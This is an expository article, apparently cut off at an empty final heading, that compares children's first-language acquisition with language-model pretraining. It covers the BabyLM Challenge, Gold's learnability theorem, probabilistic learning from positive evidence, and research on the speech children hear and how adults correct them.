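# First-language acquisition as a model for training language models, and the case for explicit instruction

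## How people learn languages and how language models are trained

First-language acquisition is how a child learns the language of the people around it without lessons. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that learns from a large body of text how probable each word is in its context. Both learn much of a language's grammar without formal lessons, but a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas developers train a large model on trillions. Some researchers have therefore tried to train models the way children learn. Others have asked whether models would learn more per word from the kind of material used in language classrooms, where teachers state rules, define words and say the same thing in several ways.

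### First and second languages

Linguists call a first language an L1 and any language learned after it an L2. L1 learning begins at birth. According to Loewen and Sato's *A Practical Guide to Second Language Teaching and Learning*, children below school age learn almost entirely from the talk around them, with very little systematic teaching from adults. By about five, a child growing up with English knows around 10,000 words and the basic rules of the grammar. Before then, children also produce forms such as *go-ed* and *sheeps*, which adults do not say, so they must be extending patterns as well as repeating what they hear.

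The typical L2 learner in a classroom is older, can usually read, and already has one language and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Students get less input, often a few hours a week, and part of it is about the language itself, such as a rule for the past tense, a list of words with translations, or a correction. A toddler uses language to get a drink or follow a story, while a student also fills gaps in sentences and chooses between tenses. Many L2 learners never take a class. For example, someone who emigrates at thirty may pick up the new language at work.

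Outcomes also differ, though less clearly than people tend to suppose. L1 learners always reach full proficiency "by definition", as Loewen and Sato put it, since they supply the standard. People who start later typically fall short of native levels, according to the research summarised in *Beyond age*. How many fall short depends on which native speakers they are compared with. In the data that *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* compares, native speakers with an average of 15.9 years of full-time education averaged 97 on a test of matching sentences to pictures, and none scored below 83. A sample closer to the general British population, with an average of 13.7 years, averaged 93, and its lowest score was 73. More late learners count as native-like when compared with this broader sample. Starting early does help people who live among speakers for years, but *The Critical Period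 Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* warns against treating this as a case for early school lessons, where the circumstances are quite different.

### Implicit and explicit learning

The distinction between first and second languages (L1 and L2) is separate from the distinction between implicit and explicit learning. L1 and L2 refer to the order in which a person encounters languages. *On the Relationship between Intrinsic Saliency and Implicit Learning of Apologetic Strategies* quotes Hulstijn's definitions of the other two terms: explicit learning is processing input with the conscious intention of finding out whether it contains regularities and working out the rules, and implicit learning is processing input without that intention.

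Experimenters separate L2 learning from explicit learning by having all participants learn the same L2, only some of them explicitly. *Can adults learn L2 grammar after prolonged exposure under incidental conditions?* describes the usual design. Some participants receive information about the target rules, or instructions to look for them. The rest get a cover task that keeps their attention on meaning, and are not warned of a test. Outside the laboratory, *Implicit Knowledge Acquisition and Potential Challenges* reports wide agreement that even L2 learners' competence consists mainly of implicit knowledge, which they can use in fluent speech but cannot put into words.

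First-language acquisition is not purely implicit either. One influential account, set out in *Brain Networks of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, holds that native speakers rely on procedural memory (used for skills and habits) for grammar, while L2 learners rely on declarative memory (used for facts) for both grammar and words. Consistent with this, native speakers can rarely state the rules they follow, but the evidence that implicit memory drives L1 grammar is weak. *Explicit but Not Implicit Memory Predicts Ultimate Attainment in the Native Language* cites a meta-analysis of 56 correlations from 665 participants, with an average of only 0.27. In its own results, explicit memory predicted native-language attainment and implicit memory did not.

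Explicit instruction is a third concept, because it refers to what the teacher does. Students may never apply a rule they were taught, and they can work out rules without being taught them.

### Predicting words

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict words withheld from a large body of text. Fine-tuning may follow, in which the model trains further on labelled examples of a narrower task. Pretraining comes in two main types.

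GPT-type models, which OpenAI introduced, process text from left to right and predict the next word. (Strictly, they work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In the sentence *my dog is hairy*, the model starts with *my* and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It does the same after *my dog* and after *my dog is*. The error for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If *hairy* got a probability of 0.01, the error is about 4.6; at 0.1, it would have been about 2.3. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

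Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the main alternative, masked-word prediction, in *BERT*, and illustrated it with the same sentence, *my dog is hairy*. Their program picks 15% of the tokens at random. If it picks *hairy*, it replaces the word with a blank 80% of the time, substitutes a random word 10% of the time, giving *my dog is apple*, and otherwise leaves the word alone. In every case the model has to predict the original word. Because any word might be scored, the model has to keep track of all of them. The method differs from GPT-type training in using context from both sides. If the program hides *dog* instead, a BERT-type model can use *is hairy* to narrow down the missing word, while a GPT-type model has to predict *dog* from *my* alone.

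The choice between masked and next-word models matters when the model is meant to stand in for a child. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that children learn to produce sentences, which masked models are not built to do, and that the probabilities from next-word models help predict how long readers look at each word. Masked models, however, have often done better on tests of understanding.

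Pretraining looks a good deal like implicit learning. Nobody labels the nouns or states that a plural subject takes a plural verb. The model learns agreement because agreement helps to predict the next word. But Hulstijn defines implicit learning in terms of conscious intention, and it is unclear what that would mean for a program adjusting numbers. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) makes a narrower comparison, between two OpenAI models and people who had learned the same artificial grammars in an earlier experiment. Both improved over the blocks of trials, and the same grammar was easier for both. The models, however, learned from examples in a prompt, with their parameters fixed, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining.

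Adding explicit instruction to the pretraining text does not change how a model learns. The model learns to predict the words of a grammar textbook by the same procedure as any other text. Only an experiment can show whether a model that can complete the sentence "a plural subject takes a plural verb" then gets more plural verbs right.

### Counting the words

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, use an estimate from all-day home recordings that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. Over twelve years that makes 24 to 84 million words, which they round up to 100 million. The estimate includes overheard speech as well as speech addressed to the child.

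Other recordings give similar results with a wider spread. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports an average of 17,267 adult words a day in recordings from the homes of 84 two-year-olds. If those days were typical, that comes to about 6.3 million words a year. The quietest home, at 4,228 words a day, would reach 1.5 million, and the most talkative, at 34,418, more than 12 million. A child in the most talkative home would pass 100 million words well before 13, so the ceiling is a reasonable round number that some children could exceed.

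Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens. That is about 20,000 times the child's 100 million words, or a little over four orders of magnitude. Published estimates of the gap vary. The account of the 2023 contest gives three or four orders of magnitude, while Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, give five to six, which would require 10 to 100 trillion words. The gap was far smaller for early models. BERT's training corpus contained 3.3 billion words, about 33 times the child's total, although BERT was trained on the whole corpus about 40 times over.

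Word counts also leave out most of the context in which children hear words. A child can see the dog being talked about, hear the speaker's tone of voice and ask questions.

### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge has made this comparison a yearly contest since 2023. Teams train a model on a child-sized amount of text, and the organisers score all the models on the same tests. Two tracks run every year: Strict, which allows at most 100 million words, and Strict-Small, which allows at most 10 million, roughly what a child hears in its first two to five years. The organisers have added and dropped other tracks.

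In the first year, teams in the standing tracks had to use the organisers' corpus. From 2024 they could use their own text within the limit, because evidence from large models had shown how much text quality matters. The official corpus also changed that year. The 100-million-word version was made up as follows, in millions of words.

| Kind of text | 2023 | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
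| Conversations with young children (CHILDES) | 4.2 | 29 | 28.4 |
| Film and television subtitles | 31.3 | 20 | 21.8 |
| Subtitles of educational videos | 10.2 | none | none |
| Other conversation | 9.3 | 9 | 7.8 |
| Books, from 2024 only children's stories | 18.2 | 26 | 25.5 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 14.7 | 15 | 15.3 |
| Ordinary Wikipedia | 10.1 | none | none |

CHILDES is a database of transcribed talk between children and adults. Since 2024 the corpus has included what the children say, so the usual label, "child-directed speech", is slightly inaccurate. Bazin and colleagues find no agreement on what a developmentally plausible corpus would contain, including how much of it should be speech, how much should come from books that adults read aloud, and whether a sentence from television should count the same as one from a parent. Freedom to choose data has widened the range further.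 They estimate that child-directed speech made up only about 10% of the mixture behind the winning entry of 2024.

Repeated passes over the text caused more argument. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023), in *Call for Papers*, set no limit on them, partly because small models need many passes to perform their best and partly because people too can go on learning from their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that this makes a strong assumption about the mind without support. The account of the 2023 contest does cite research on memory replay, but replaying some experiences is very different from training on every sentence twenty times, as the contest's baseline models did.

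In *BabyLM Turns 3*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) introduced a cap on the number of words a model may see in training, including repeats. The limit is 100 million for Strict-Small models and 1 billion for Strict models, which usually means ten passes through the training data. They judged tens or hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child, and noted that in 2024 more computation was associated with higher scores, which favours well-equipped groups. Even under the cap, a Strict model sees ten times as many words as the child it is meant to resemble.

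These limits still stood in 2026. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes a new track that mixes English, Dutch and Chinese, and a cleaned corpus released after other researchers found hateful and sexualised sentences in the old one. The standing tracks now also allow a second, already trained model to act as a teacher. The teacher may write text or give feedback, but its text counts towards the word limit, and the model being trained may not see the teacher's internal numbers or output probabilities.

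### The tests

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests a model's grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other is an ungrammatical version that differs as little as possible, such as *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim*. The model scores a point if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. For a GPT-type model, the probability of a sentence is the product of its next-word probabilities. For a BERT-type model, the scorer hides each word in turn and adds up the log probabilities the model gives the hidden words. Individual English speakers agreed with the intended answer 88.6% of the time, and a majority vote of twenty people agreed with it 96.4% of the time.

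BabyLM scores are not comparable with published scores on the full BLiMP test because the organisers drop every item containing a word that appears fewer than twice in the small corpus. In 2023, this left 2,676 of 8,000 sentence pairs in the category on the limits to how English forms questions. There is a deeper doubt about testing models by comparing paired sentences. People can judge a sentence on its own, and Bazin and colleagues cite work arguing that the probability a model gives to a sentence depends mainly on its meaning. BLiMP partly addresses this objection by keeping the two sentences in each pair nearly identical.

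The BLiMP supplement, which the organisers wrote for the 2023 contest, scores models the same way on topics that BLiMP leaves out, mainly questions and dialogue. After the question *Who mopped?*, a model should give the answer *A doctor* a higher probability than *The tiles*. A model might get this wrong because tiles are associated with mopping.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) collects nine tasks, among them judging whether two sentences are paraphrases and whether one follows from another. Its accompanying diagnostic set includes the pair *I have never seen a hummingbird not flying* and *I have never seen a hummingbird*. The second implies the first, but not the other way round. BabyLM uses some of these tasks and some from a successor, SuperGLUE. Small models did no better than chance when the organisers tested them directly, so each model is first fine-tuned on labelled examples.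 In 2023 the number of examples ranged from under a thousand for some tasks to around 260,000 for the largest inference task. A GLUE score therefore reflects both what the model learned in pretraining and how well it learns from labels afterwards.

EWoK, which joined the contest in 2024, tests basic knowledge of the world. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,374 items, which cover eleven domains, from social relations to the behaviour of materials. In one item, the piano is in front of Ali, and Ali turns left. A model should now give *The piano is right of Ali* a higher probability than it would if Ali had turned right, and *The piano is left of Ali* a lower one. Because the comparison is between two contexts for the same sentence, a model does not score better by giving one of the sentences a higher probability in general. *Subword Segmental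 BabyLMs* (2026) lists the tests in the 2026 contest, which also check how closely a model's predictions match people's reading times and the ages at which children learn particular words.

### Two strategies

A fixed word limit forces a choice about which text to train on. One strategy is to copy how children learn, by training on speech to children in roughly the order a child would meet it, perhaps with the kind of responses a parent gives. The other is to teach the model as adults are taught, by using part of the limit for stated grammar, definitions and rewordings. *Are BabyLMs Second Language Learners?* (2024) brought this approach to the contest. The comparison with adults is imperfect because adults in a language course can already understand explanations in their first language. A model at the beginning of pretraining has no first language, so it must learn to read the explanations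 from the same limited supply of words.

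## What theory says can be learned from examples alone

How much a learner could gain from stated rules depends on how much it can work out without them. Researchers have argued about this since 1967, when E. Mark Gold proved that correct sentences alone are not enough, in general, to determine which language they come from. Many linguists took the proof as evidence that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. Later work on learners that use probabilities reached more positive results about learning from examples, and its calculations give a rough idea of how many examples one rule could replace.

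### Gold's theorem

Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. The learner starts with a list of candidate languages, one of which is correct. Sentences arrive one at a time, and after each one the learner guesses a language from the list. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if, after some finite number of sentences, its guess is correct and never changes. It need not know that it has finished. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner can do this for every language in the class, whatever the order of the sentences, as long as every sentence in the language eventually appears.

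Gold compared two sources of examples. A *text* contains only sentences of the language, while an *informant* labels every possible string of words as inside or outside the language. According to Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner with an informant can learn the whole class of context-sensitive languages, but a learner with a text cannot learn even the much simpler class of regular languages.

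Johnson (2004) sets out the reasoning in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, and a toy case illustrates it. Suppose Language 1 contains only *the dog is old*, Language 2 adds *the dog is very old*, Language 3 adds *the dog is very very old*, and so on. A final, unlimited language allows any number of *very*s. No learner can succeed on all of these languages, because an adversary can choose examples that make it fail on at least one. The adversary repeats *the dog is old* until the learner guesses Language 1, then adds *the dog is very old* and repeats both sentences until the learner guesses Language 2, and continues in the same way. If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, the adversary repeats that stage's sentences forever, and the learner fails on a finite language. If the learner always makes the expected guess, it hears exactly the sentences of the unlimited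 language but changes its guess infinitely often, so it fails on that language.

A learner that guesses the unlimited language early faces the problem that worried linguists. If the true language is Language 3, every sentence the learner hears also belongs to the unlimited language, so no later sentence can show that the guess was too large.

An informant removes the difficulty because the learner can go down its list and always guess the first candidate that fits every example so far. A candidate that is missing a sentence fails when that sentence appears. A candidate that includes a wrong sentence, such as *the dog is very very very old*, fails when that sentence appears labelled as wrong. Only finitely many candidates come before the right one, and each is wrong about some string, so the examples eventually rule them all out. A text has no sentences labelled as wrong, so it can rule out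 only the candidates that are missing a sentence.

Gold's informant labels every possible string, which is far more than any parent does. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) calls the premise that infants learn from correct examples alone "now-contentious". The next section covers how often adults correct children.

### From the theorem to innate grammar

The *poverty of the stimulus* argument is older and broader than Gold's theorem. Ambridge (2024), in *Language Acquisition*, defines it as the claim that nobody could work out the rules of a language just by hearing sentences that follow them. Noam Chomsky concluded that children must have innate constraints on language learning, which linguists call universal grammar. Theories differ on what it contains, but most include at least the categories of noun and verb and some basic rules for combining them.

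A learner who hears only correct examples may adopt a rule that is too general. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) gives the example of shortening *is*. A child who hears *she's tall* and *he's taller than she is* might conclude that *is* can always shrink to *'s*. English speakers never say *he is taller than she's*, but nothing the child hears contradicts the broader rule, because every shortened *is* fits it. Children do end up with the restriction, so either something in the input reveals it or they had it from the start.

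Johnson argues that Gold's theorem does not prove the second alternative, though it appears to, and also rejects several popular objections to the theorem. The difficulty comes from how the candidate languages nest inside one another, not from the complexity of any one language, since a learner that always guesses English learns English. A built-in preference for simpler grammars does not help, because the proof covers every possible learner, including those with preferences.

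Johnson argues that Gold's sense of "learnable" neither implies the ordinary sense nor follows from it. Gold's learner has unlimited time but must succeed even against an adversary that watches its guesses. A child needs to succeed only in normal surroundings, but within a few years and after about 4.3 million sentences, by one estimate Johnson cites. Johnson compares Gold's theorem with Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which causes no trouble for actual calculators.

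Even a sound argument for constraints would leave open where they come from. Everyone agrees that children have unlearned abilities, and the dispute, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* explains, is over whether any of those abilities are specifically linguistic. Chater (2004), in *What can be learned from positive data*, adds that if learning from positive examples alone were a problem for language, it would be a problem for any learning from experience. A toddler, for example, learns that dropped cups fall without a list of things that cups cannot do.

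### Producing sentences is easier than naming the language

Language models learn to write grammatical text from ordinary text, which seems to conflict with Gold's result. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's adversary but changed the task. Their learner only has to produce new sentences in the language, not identify it, and they proved that this is possible for any list of candidate languages that are each infinite. Suppose the candidates are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", and the learner has seen only even-length strings. It cannot tell which language the examples come from, but it can keep producing new even-length strings, which belong to both.

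A cautious learner may use an ever smaller part of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that, for most collections of languages, many models cannot both avoid every invalid sentence and cover the whole language if they learn from correct examples alone. This large class of models includes next-word predictors. A learner that also sees incorrect examples can do both for any countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that the feedback developers give models after pretraining plays the role of the incorrect examples.

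Fluent output alone is weak evidence that a model can distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Benchmarks such as BLiMP test this more directly by pairing one of each.

### When absence becomes evidence

Gold's learner cannot use frequency as evidence. A sentence heard a million times counts no more than one heard once, and the absence of a sentence is not evidence against it, since it might still appear. But an English speaker who has heard *went* thousands of times and never heard an adult say *goed* concludes that *goed* is wrong. Chater and Vitányi, in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, call this implicit negative evidence; other authors call it indirect negative evidence. Gold's learner cannot make this inference because an adversary could withhold a grammatical *goed* until the learner had heard *went* a billion times.

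James Horning showed in 1969 that more can be learned from examples alone if sentences are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution. That assumption is too strong for conversation, where an answer depends on the question before it. Chater and Vitányi make the weaker assumption that a computable process with a random element generates the sentences. Their ideal learner favours the hypotheses that give the shortest description of what it has heard, and uses them to predict the next word.

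They prove that the probability this learner gives to ungrammatical next words, added up over an endless corpus, is finite. The total is at most proportional to the length of the shortest program that could generate the corpus. The learner may make more mistakes on the way to a complicated language than to a simple one, but in either case the mistakes must die out. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) gives an algorithm that recovers from over-general guesses with probability 1, given enough data and computing time.

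Gold's theorem still holds. As Johnson points out, it applies even to learners who treat absence as evidence, because an adversary can choose sentences that mislead them. The two sides disagree about which idealisation suits a child. Chater and Vitányi also require less of the learner, which must predict well but need not identify the exact grammar. That seems right for people, since two native speakers rarely agree about every sentence.

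Chater and Vitányi acknowledge serious limits to their result. No real learner can always find the shortest description, because the calculation is uncomputable. The proof also allows unlimited input and ignores speech errors. It therefore shows that the sentences contain the information, but not whether a child or a model can extract it from 100 million words.

A language model does at least learn from the absence of words in its training text. Its probabilities for the next word must add up to one, so when training raises the probability of the word that came next, the combined probability of the other words falls. Each *went* makes *goed* a little less likely, without anyone marking *goed* as an error.

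### How much twenty examples are worth

The verb *donate* shows how the calculation works. Most English speakers accept *she donated her books to the library* and reject *she donated the library her books*, although *give* allows both orders. Suppose a learner has heard *donate* 20 times, always with *to*. On a strict grammar, *to* is the only option, so each use had probability 1. On a looser grammar, *donate* works like *give*, and speakers would have chosen the other order 20% of the time. Each use then had probability 0.8, and all 20 together had probability 0.8^20, or about 0.0115. The evidence therefore favours the strict grammar by about 87 to 1, and a learner that began undecided between the two should now be almost 99% sure of the strict one.

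The answer depends heavily on how often the looser grammar would have produced the missing form.

| Share of uses the looser grammar gives to the other order | Evidence for the strict grammar after 20 uses | Uses needed for about 87 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87 to 1 | 20 |
| 10% | 8 to 1 | 42 |
| 2% | 1.5 to 1 | 221 |
| 1% | 1.2 to 1 | 444 |

The calculation also assumes that the 20 uses are independent. If they came from one parent repeating a favourite phrase, they would be much weaker evidence.

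Hsu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of compression. An efficient code uses log2(1/p) bits for an event of probability p, so the looser grammar needs 0.32 bits per use to record that the speaker chose *to*. The strict grammar needs no bits for this, but it is longer because it includes the restriction. After 20 uses it has saved 6.4 bits, which corresponds to the same factor of about 87. Singling out one verb among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so if the restriction added that much length, a learner would need 31 uses before the strict grammar gave a shorter total description.

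Anne Hsu and Nick Chater applied this method to a range of restrictions in English, using adult speech and writing as a stand-in for what a learner hears. An ideal learner would need between a few months and more than a lifetime of input, depending on the restriction. In a later experiment, 200 native speakers judged sentences testing 15 of these constructions. The less input a restriction should need, the more clearly people preferred the grammatical version, with a correlation of 0.67. This fits the idea that people learn a form is ungrammatical from not hearing it, though 15 constructions are few and the estimates are based on language that differs from what children hear.

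### What a stated rule could save

The *donate* example also illustrates the basic case for explicit instruction. The sentence "*Donate* never takes the recipient straight after the verb" has nine words. If a learner knows that such statements are right 99 times in 100, that sentence takes it from undecided to 99% sure. Reaching about the same confidence from examples takes twenty sentences of seven words each, or 140 words. If the missing order would make up only 2% of uses even if it were allowed, the examples would take more than 1,500 words. A rule that covers *explain* and *report* along with *donate* saves even more words.

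These figures overstate the rule's advantage, because the 140 words of examples also show the learner how *books* and *library* behave, and a normal corpus contains many such examples anyway. The saving should be largest for restrictions that are slow to learn from ordinary text, and small for something like subject-verb order, which nearly every sentence shows.

To use the rule, the learner must also know what a recipient and a verb are, and then change how it treats sentences about donating. The later section on training with second-language teaching material discusses whether a model can read a rule before it knows the language.

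### Should a machine learn like a child?

The theory so far concerns what the input contains and leaves open which input to choose. Children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, so that much input must be enough for some learner. Supporters of training models the way children learn start from this fact, but children also have human brains and human company. Ambridge describes how a child might recognise *Do you want some juice?* as a question from the intonation, the open bottle, the cup and the parent's raised eyebrows. Transcripts contain only the words, and children's success does not show that the words are enough.

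Researchers who want models that explain people have a different reason to imitate the child's situation. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, drawing on the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux, argue that researchers can rebuild that situation piece by piece, adding pictures, conversation or innate biases, and see which pieces reduce the amount of language a model needs. Warstadt and Samuel Bowman also argue that the fewer the differences between model and child, the more likely it is that an experiment on the model also applies to the child. Researchers can easily remove all questions from a training corpus, which they couldn't do with the speech a toddler hears over a year.

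Training on a child-sized amount of text also bears on the poverty of the stimulus, the argument that children hear too little language to learn grammar without innate knowledge. A model with no built-in grammar that learns syntax from trillions of words is poor evidence against universal grammar, because no child hears so much. Success on 100 million words would be much better evidence. The comparison would still need care, because Bazin and colleagues find that child-like text has only limited effects on grammar scores (covered in the section on training with child-like data) and take this as a sign that models and infants compute differently. This scientific argument gives no reason to imitate children if the goal is only to train a good model on little text.

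One of the main objections to training language models the way children learn comes from evolution. Hsu and colleagues note that many theorists expect the child's mind to fit human language closely, either because brains adapted to language or because languages changed to suit brains. They add that people presumably share the internal code in which they form hypotheses, so each generation learns a language shaped by minds like its own. A newly initialised network has no such history, so the input that suits a child may not suit it.

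A head start of this kind is limited to a fixed size. By the invariance theorem, switching from one general-purpose code to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant number of bits. That constant matters less as the input grows, which may partly explain why very large models do without the head start. At 10 million words it could still be decisive, and Hsu and colleagues themselves say that the choice of code is crucial in practice. Designers can also build biases into a network, though they would first have to know which ones children have.

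Models and children also differ in mechanism and aim. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and pretraining rewards them only for predicting words, whereas a child uses language to get things and to understand people. Hsu and colleagues show that, in principle, an ideal predictor also learns to judge grammaticality and to produce sentences that resemble what others say. But to learn what sentences mean, it needs sentences paired with interpretations, which plain text does not provide.

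There is also no general reason why the human route should be best for a machine. Toddlers learn from simple talk about the here and now partly because they cannot read or follow a grammar lesson. A model can train on an encyclopedia from the start, so a designer who copies the child's input may be copying the child's limitations. Still, childhood is the only route that has demonstrably led to full command of a language from so few words. Language courses, whose students already know a first language, have no such record. Researchers can measure which kind of text teaches a model more per word by training the same model on equal amounts of each.

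## What studies of children's surroundings show

To train a model on a child's input, a researcher has to know what children hear and from whom. Psychologists and linguists have recorded families for about sixty years, counting words, classifying adults' replies and comparing communities. They have found that children learn to talk in such different surroundings that there is no single "child's input" to copy.

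### How much children hear

Hu and colleagues' figure of under 100 million words by age 13 traces back to recordings of families around Denver. Between 2006 and 2009, 329 English-speaking families with children aged 2 to 48 months put a recorder in the child's clothing for one day a month. Software estimated how many words adults spoke near the child. Across 3,213 twelve-hour recordings, the average was about 12,700 words a day, or 4.6 million a year, and it hardly changed with age after the first few months. The count includes any clear adult speech within about ten feet but excludes television and other children.

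Ordinary families differ widely in how many words their children hear. Children in the top 2% of households heard about 20,500 more words a day than those in the bottom 2%, or roughly 30 million more over their first four years. In the 1990s Betty Hart and Todd Risley had reported a gap of that size between children of professional parents and children in families on welfare, but they recorded only 42 families, for one hour a month. In Denver, children of college graduates heard about 4 million more words by the age of four than children whose mothers had the least schooling. None of the parents had reported a language disorder in their child, so a model can be childlike without training on one particular number of words.

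The software also counted conversational turns, in which adult and child respond to each other within five seconds. The number of turns accounted for 9 to 14% of the differences in children's scores on language and cognitive tests, and the number of adult words for at most 8%. *Language Experience in the Second Year of Life and Language Outcomes* (Gilkerson, Richards and Warren, 2018) reports that turn-taking at 18 to 24 months predicted IQ and language skills in 146 children retested at ages 9 to 14.

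Bergelson (2023), in *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*, used more than 2,500 daylong recordings from 12 countries. Children produced 27 more vocalisations for every 100 adult vocalisations an hour that they heard, according to Medical Xpress' *Study analyzes what babies hear, say on six continents* (2023). Mothers' education made no detectable difference to how much their children spoke, whereas in Denver the children of the most educated mothers had vocalised 42% more than those of the least educated.

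These correlations do not prove that talk and turn-taking cause better language. A child who talks early gets more replies, and children of talkative parents inherit their parents' genes as well as hearing more talk. The number of words is the easiest quantity to copy when training a model, but it is a weaker predictor than turn-taking. A corpus supplies millions of words but no replies to the model's own output.

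### Whether adults correct children

Correction matters because, by Gold's theorem, information about which sentences are wrong lets a learner master far more kinds of language. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon (1970) looked for such correction in recordings of three American children, Adam, Eve and Sarah. They found no difference in grammar between the sentences a parent approved, with phrases such as *that's right*, and those a parent disapproved. Parents responded to whether a sentence was true. When Eve said of her mother *he a girl*, her mother agreed. When Sarah said *there's the animal farmhouse*, which is grammatical, her mother corrected her because the building was a lighthouse. On this evidence, a training corpus without explicit correction isn't missing anything that children get.

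Later researchers found subtler signals that a sentence was wrong. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, Rebecca Treiman and Maita Schneiderman (1984) reported that mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 21% of their children's ungrammatical sentences, often correcting the mistake, and 12% of the grammatical ones. Gary Marcus (1993) replied that these signals were too noisy for children to rely on. Not all parents give them, they fade as children get older, and he calculated that a child would have to say the same sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably sure it was wrong.

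The number is so high because the mothers' responses give conflicting evidence. Mothers repeated 21% of wrong sentences and 12% of right ones, so a repeat favours "wrong" by 1.75 to 1. But most sentences get no repeat, and each of those favours "right" by 88 to 79, or about 1.1 to 1. A child would therefore need on average about 140 attempts at one wrong sentence to reach odds of 99 to 1 against it. Marcus concluded that children must have some internal way of dropping their errors. A language model can drop errors by learning from the fact that some forms never appear.

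Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark (2003) studied reformulations, in which an adult says what the child seems to have meant in the usual form, often to check that they have understood. If a child says *he falled*, the adult may ask *he fell down?* In recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two French, adults reformulated sentences with errors more often than they repeated correct ones. They did so at similar rates for mistakes in pronunciation, word form, word choice and syntax. The children showed that they noticed by taking up the new form, acknowledging it, or objecting when the adult had misunderstood.

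A reformulation carries more information than Marcus's calculation allows for, because the calculation treats each reply only as evidence for or against one sentence. A reformulation puts the adult's form right after the child's, for a meaning they both have in mind, and one such contrast may be enough to learn *fell*. There is less evidence that children do learn this way. Matthew Saxton, Phillip Backley and Clare Gallaway (2005) recorded 12 two-year-olds twice, 12 weeks apart, and corrective replies were associated with later improvement on 3 of 13 kinds of error. Hearing the right form at other times did not predict improvement. Mitja Nikolaus, Laurent Prévot and Abdellah Fourtassi (2022) found more basic feedback, on whether speech was intelligible. Adults answered intelligible speech more often than unintelligible speech, and children tended to speak more clearly after a reply or a request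 to clarify.

A transcript preserves part of the feedback a child gets, because the child's mistake and the adult's version appear one after the other. But a model trained to predict the next word learns to predict the mistake as well as the adult's version. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, labelled who was speaking in their transcripts, because models did worse without the labels. No transcript contains replies to the model's own mistakes. Providing those replies requires a person or another program to read what the model writes.

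### How adults talk to young children

The best-known features of child-directed speech are acoustic. *Investigation of Pitch and Tone Preference of Preschool Children in Mandarin* lists exaggerated pitch, a slower rate and exaggerated vowels. These features vary between languages. According to *Vowel acoustics of Nungon child-directed speech, adult dyadic conversation, and foreigner-directed monologues*, speakers of Nungon in Papua New Guinea raise their pitch for two- and three-year-olds but do not exaggerate their vowels. A text corpus loses these acoustic features but preserves the short utterances, which average about four words in the CHILDES transcripts.

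Mothers speak to young children in short sentences, but the grammar of those sentences is not necessarily simple. Elissa Newport, Henry Gleitman and Lila Gleitman (1977) recorded 15 mothers talking to their daughters, aged one to two, and to a researcher. Sentences to the children averaged about four words, against about twelve to the adult, and nearly all were fluent and grammatical. But only 30% were plain statements, compared with 87% of those to the adult. Most of the rest were questions and commands, which are arguably harder to analyse, since an English question moves the auxiliary (*Is he eating?*) and a command drops the subject. The mothers also did not match their grammar closely to what the child could already say. They seem to have been trying to manage a young, easily distracted child rather than teach her syntax.

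Newport and her colleagues did find that children whose mothers asked more yes/no questions, which put the auxiliary at the front, learned auxiliaries faster. This is a reason to include plenty of questions in a training corpus, but not to sort the corpus from simple statements to complex sentences, an order that follows textbooks rather than mothers' speech.

Repetition is a more promising feature to copy. Aylin Küntay and Dan Slobin (1996), who studied a Turkish mother's speech, introduced the term variation set for a run of utterances that express the same intention in different forms. About a fifth of the mother's utterances belonged to such sets. An English example is *Put your shoes on. Can you put them on? Put on your blue shoes.* A child who grasps the request can follow all three sentences. No single sentence shows that *your shoes* is a unit, but comparing them does, because *them*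 can replace the whole phrase, the phrase can come before or after *on*, and *blue* can go inside it.

Variation sets make the child's input resemble a language course, which also says one thing in several ways. The parent does not say that the sentences mean the same, but the shoes and the parent's impatience make it fairly clear. In text, the only clue is the position of the sentences. Shuffling a corpus sentence by sentence would therefore destroy the effect, as would removing near-duplicates, a common way of cleaning text for large models.

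The mixture also changes with age. Mats Wirén and colleagues (2016) found that variation sets made up a shrinking share of speech to Swedish children as they grew. In US and Canadian homes, Bergelson (2019) found that the proportion of speech addressed to the child rises with age because adults speak less to each other. Ordering training data by the child's age would therefore put more repetition and overheard speech first, unlike ordering sentences by length.

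### Where adults rarely talk to infants

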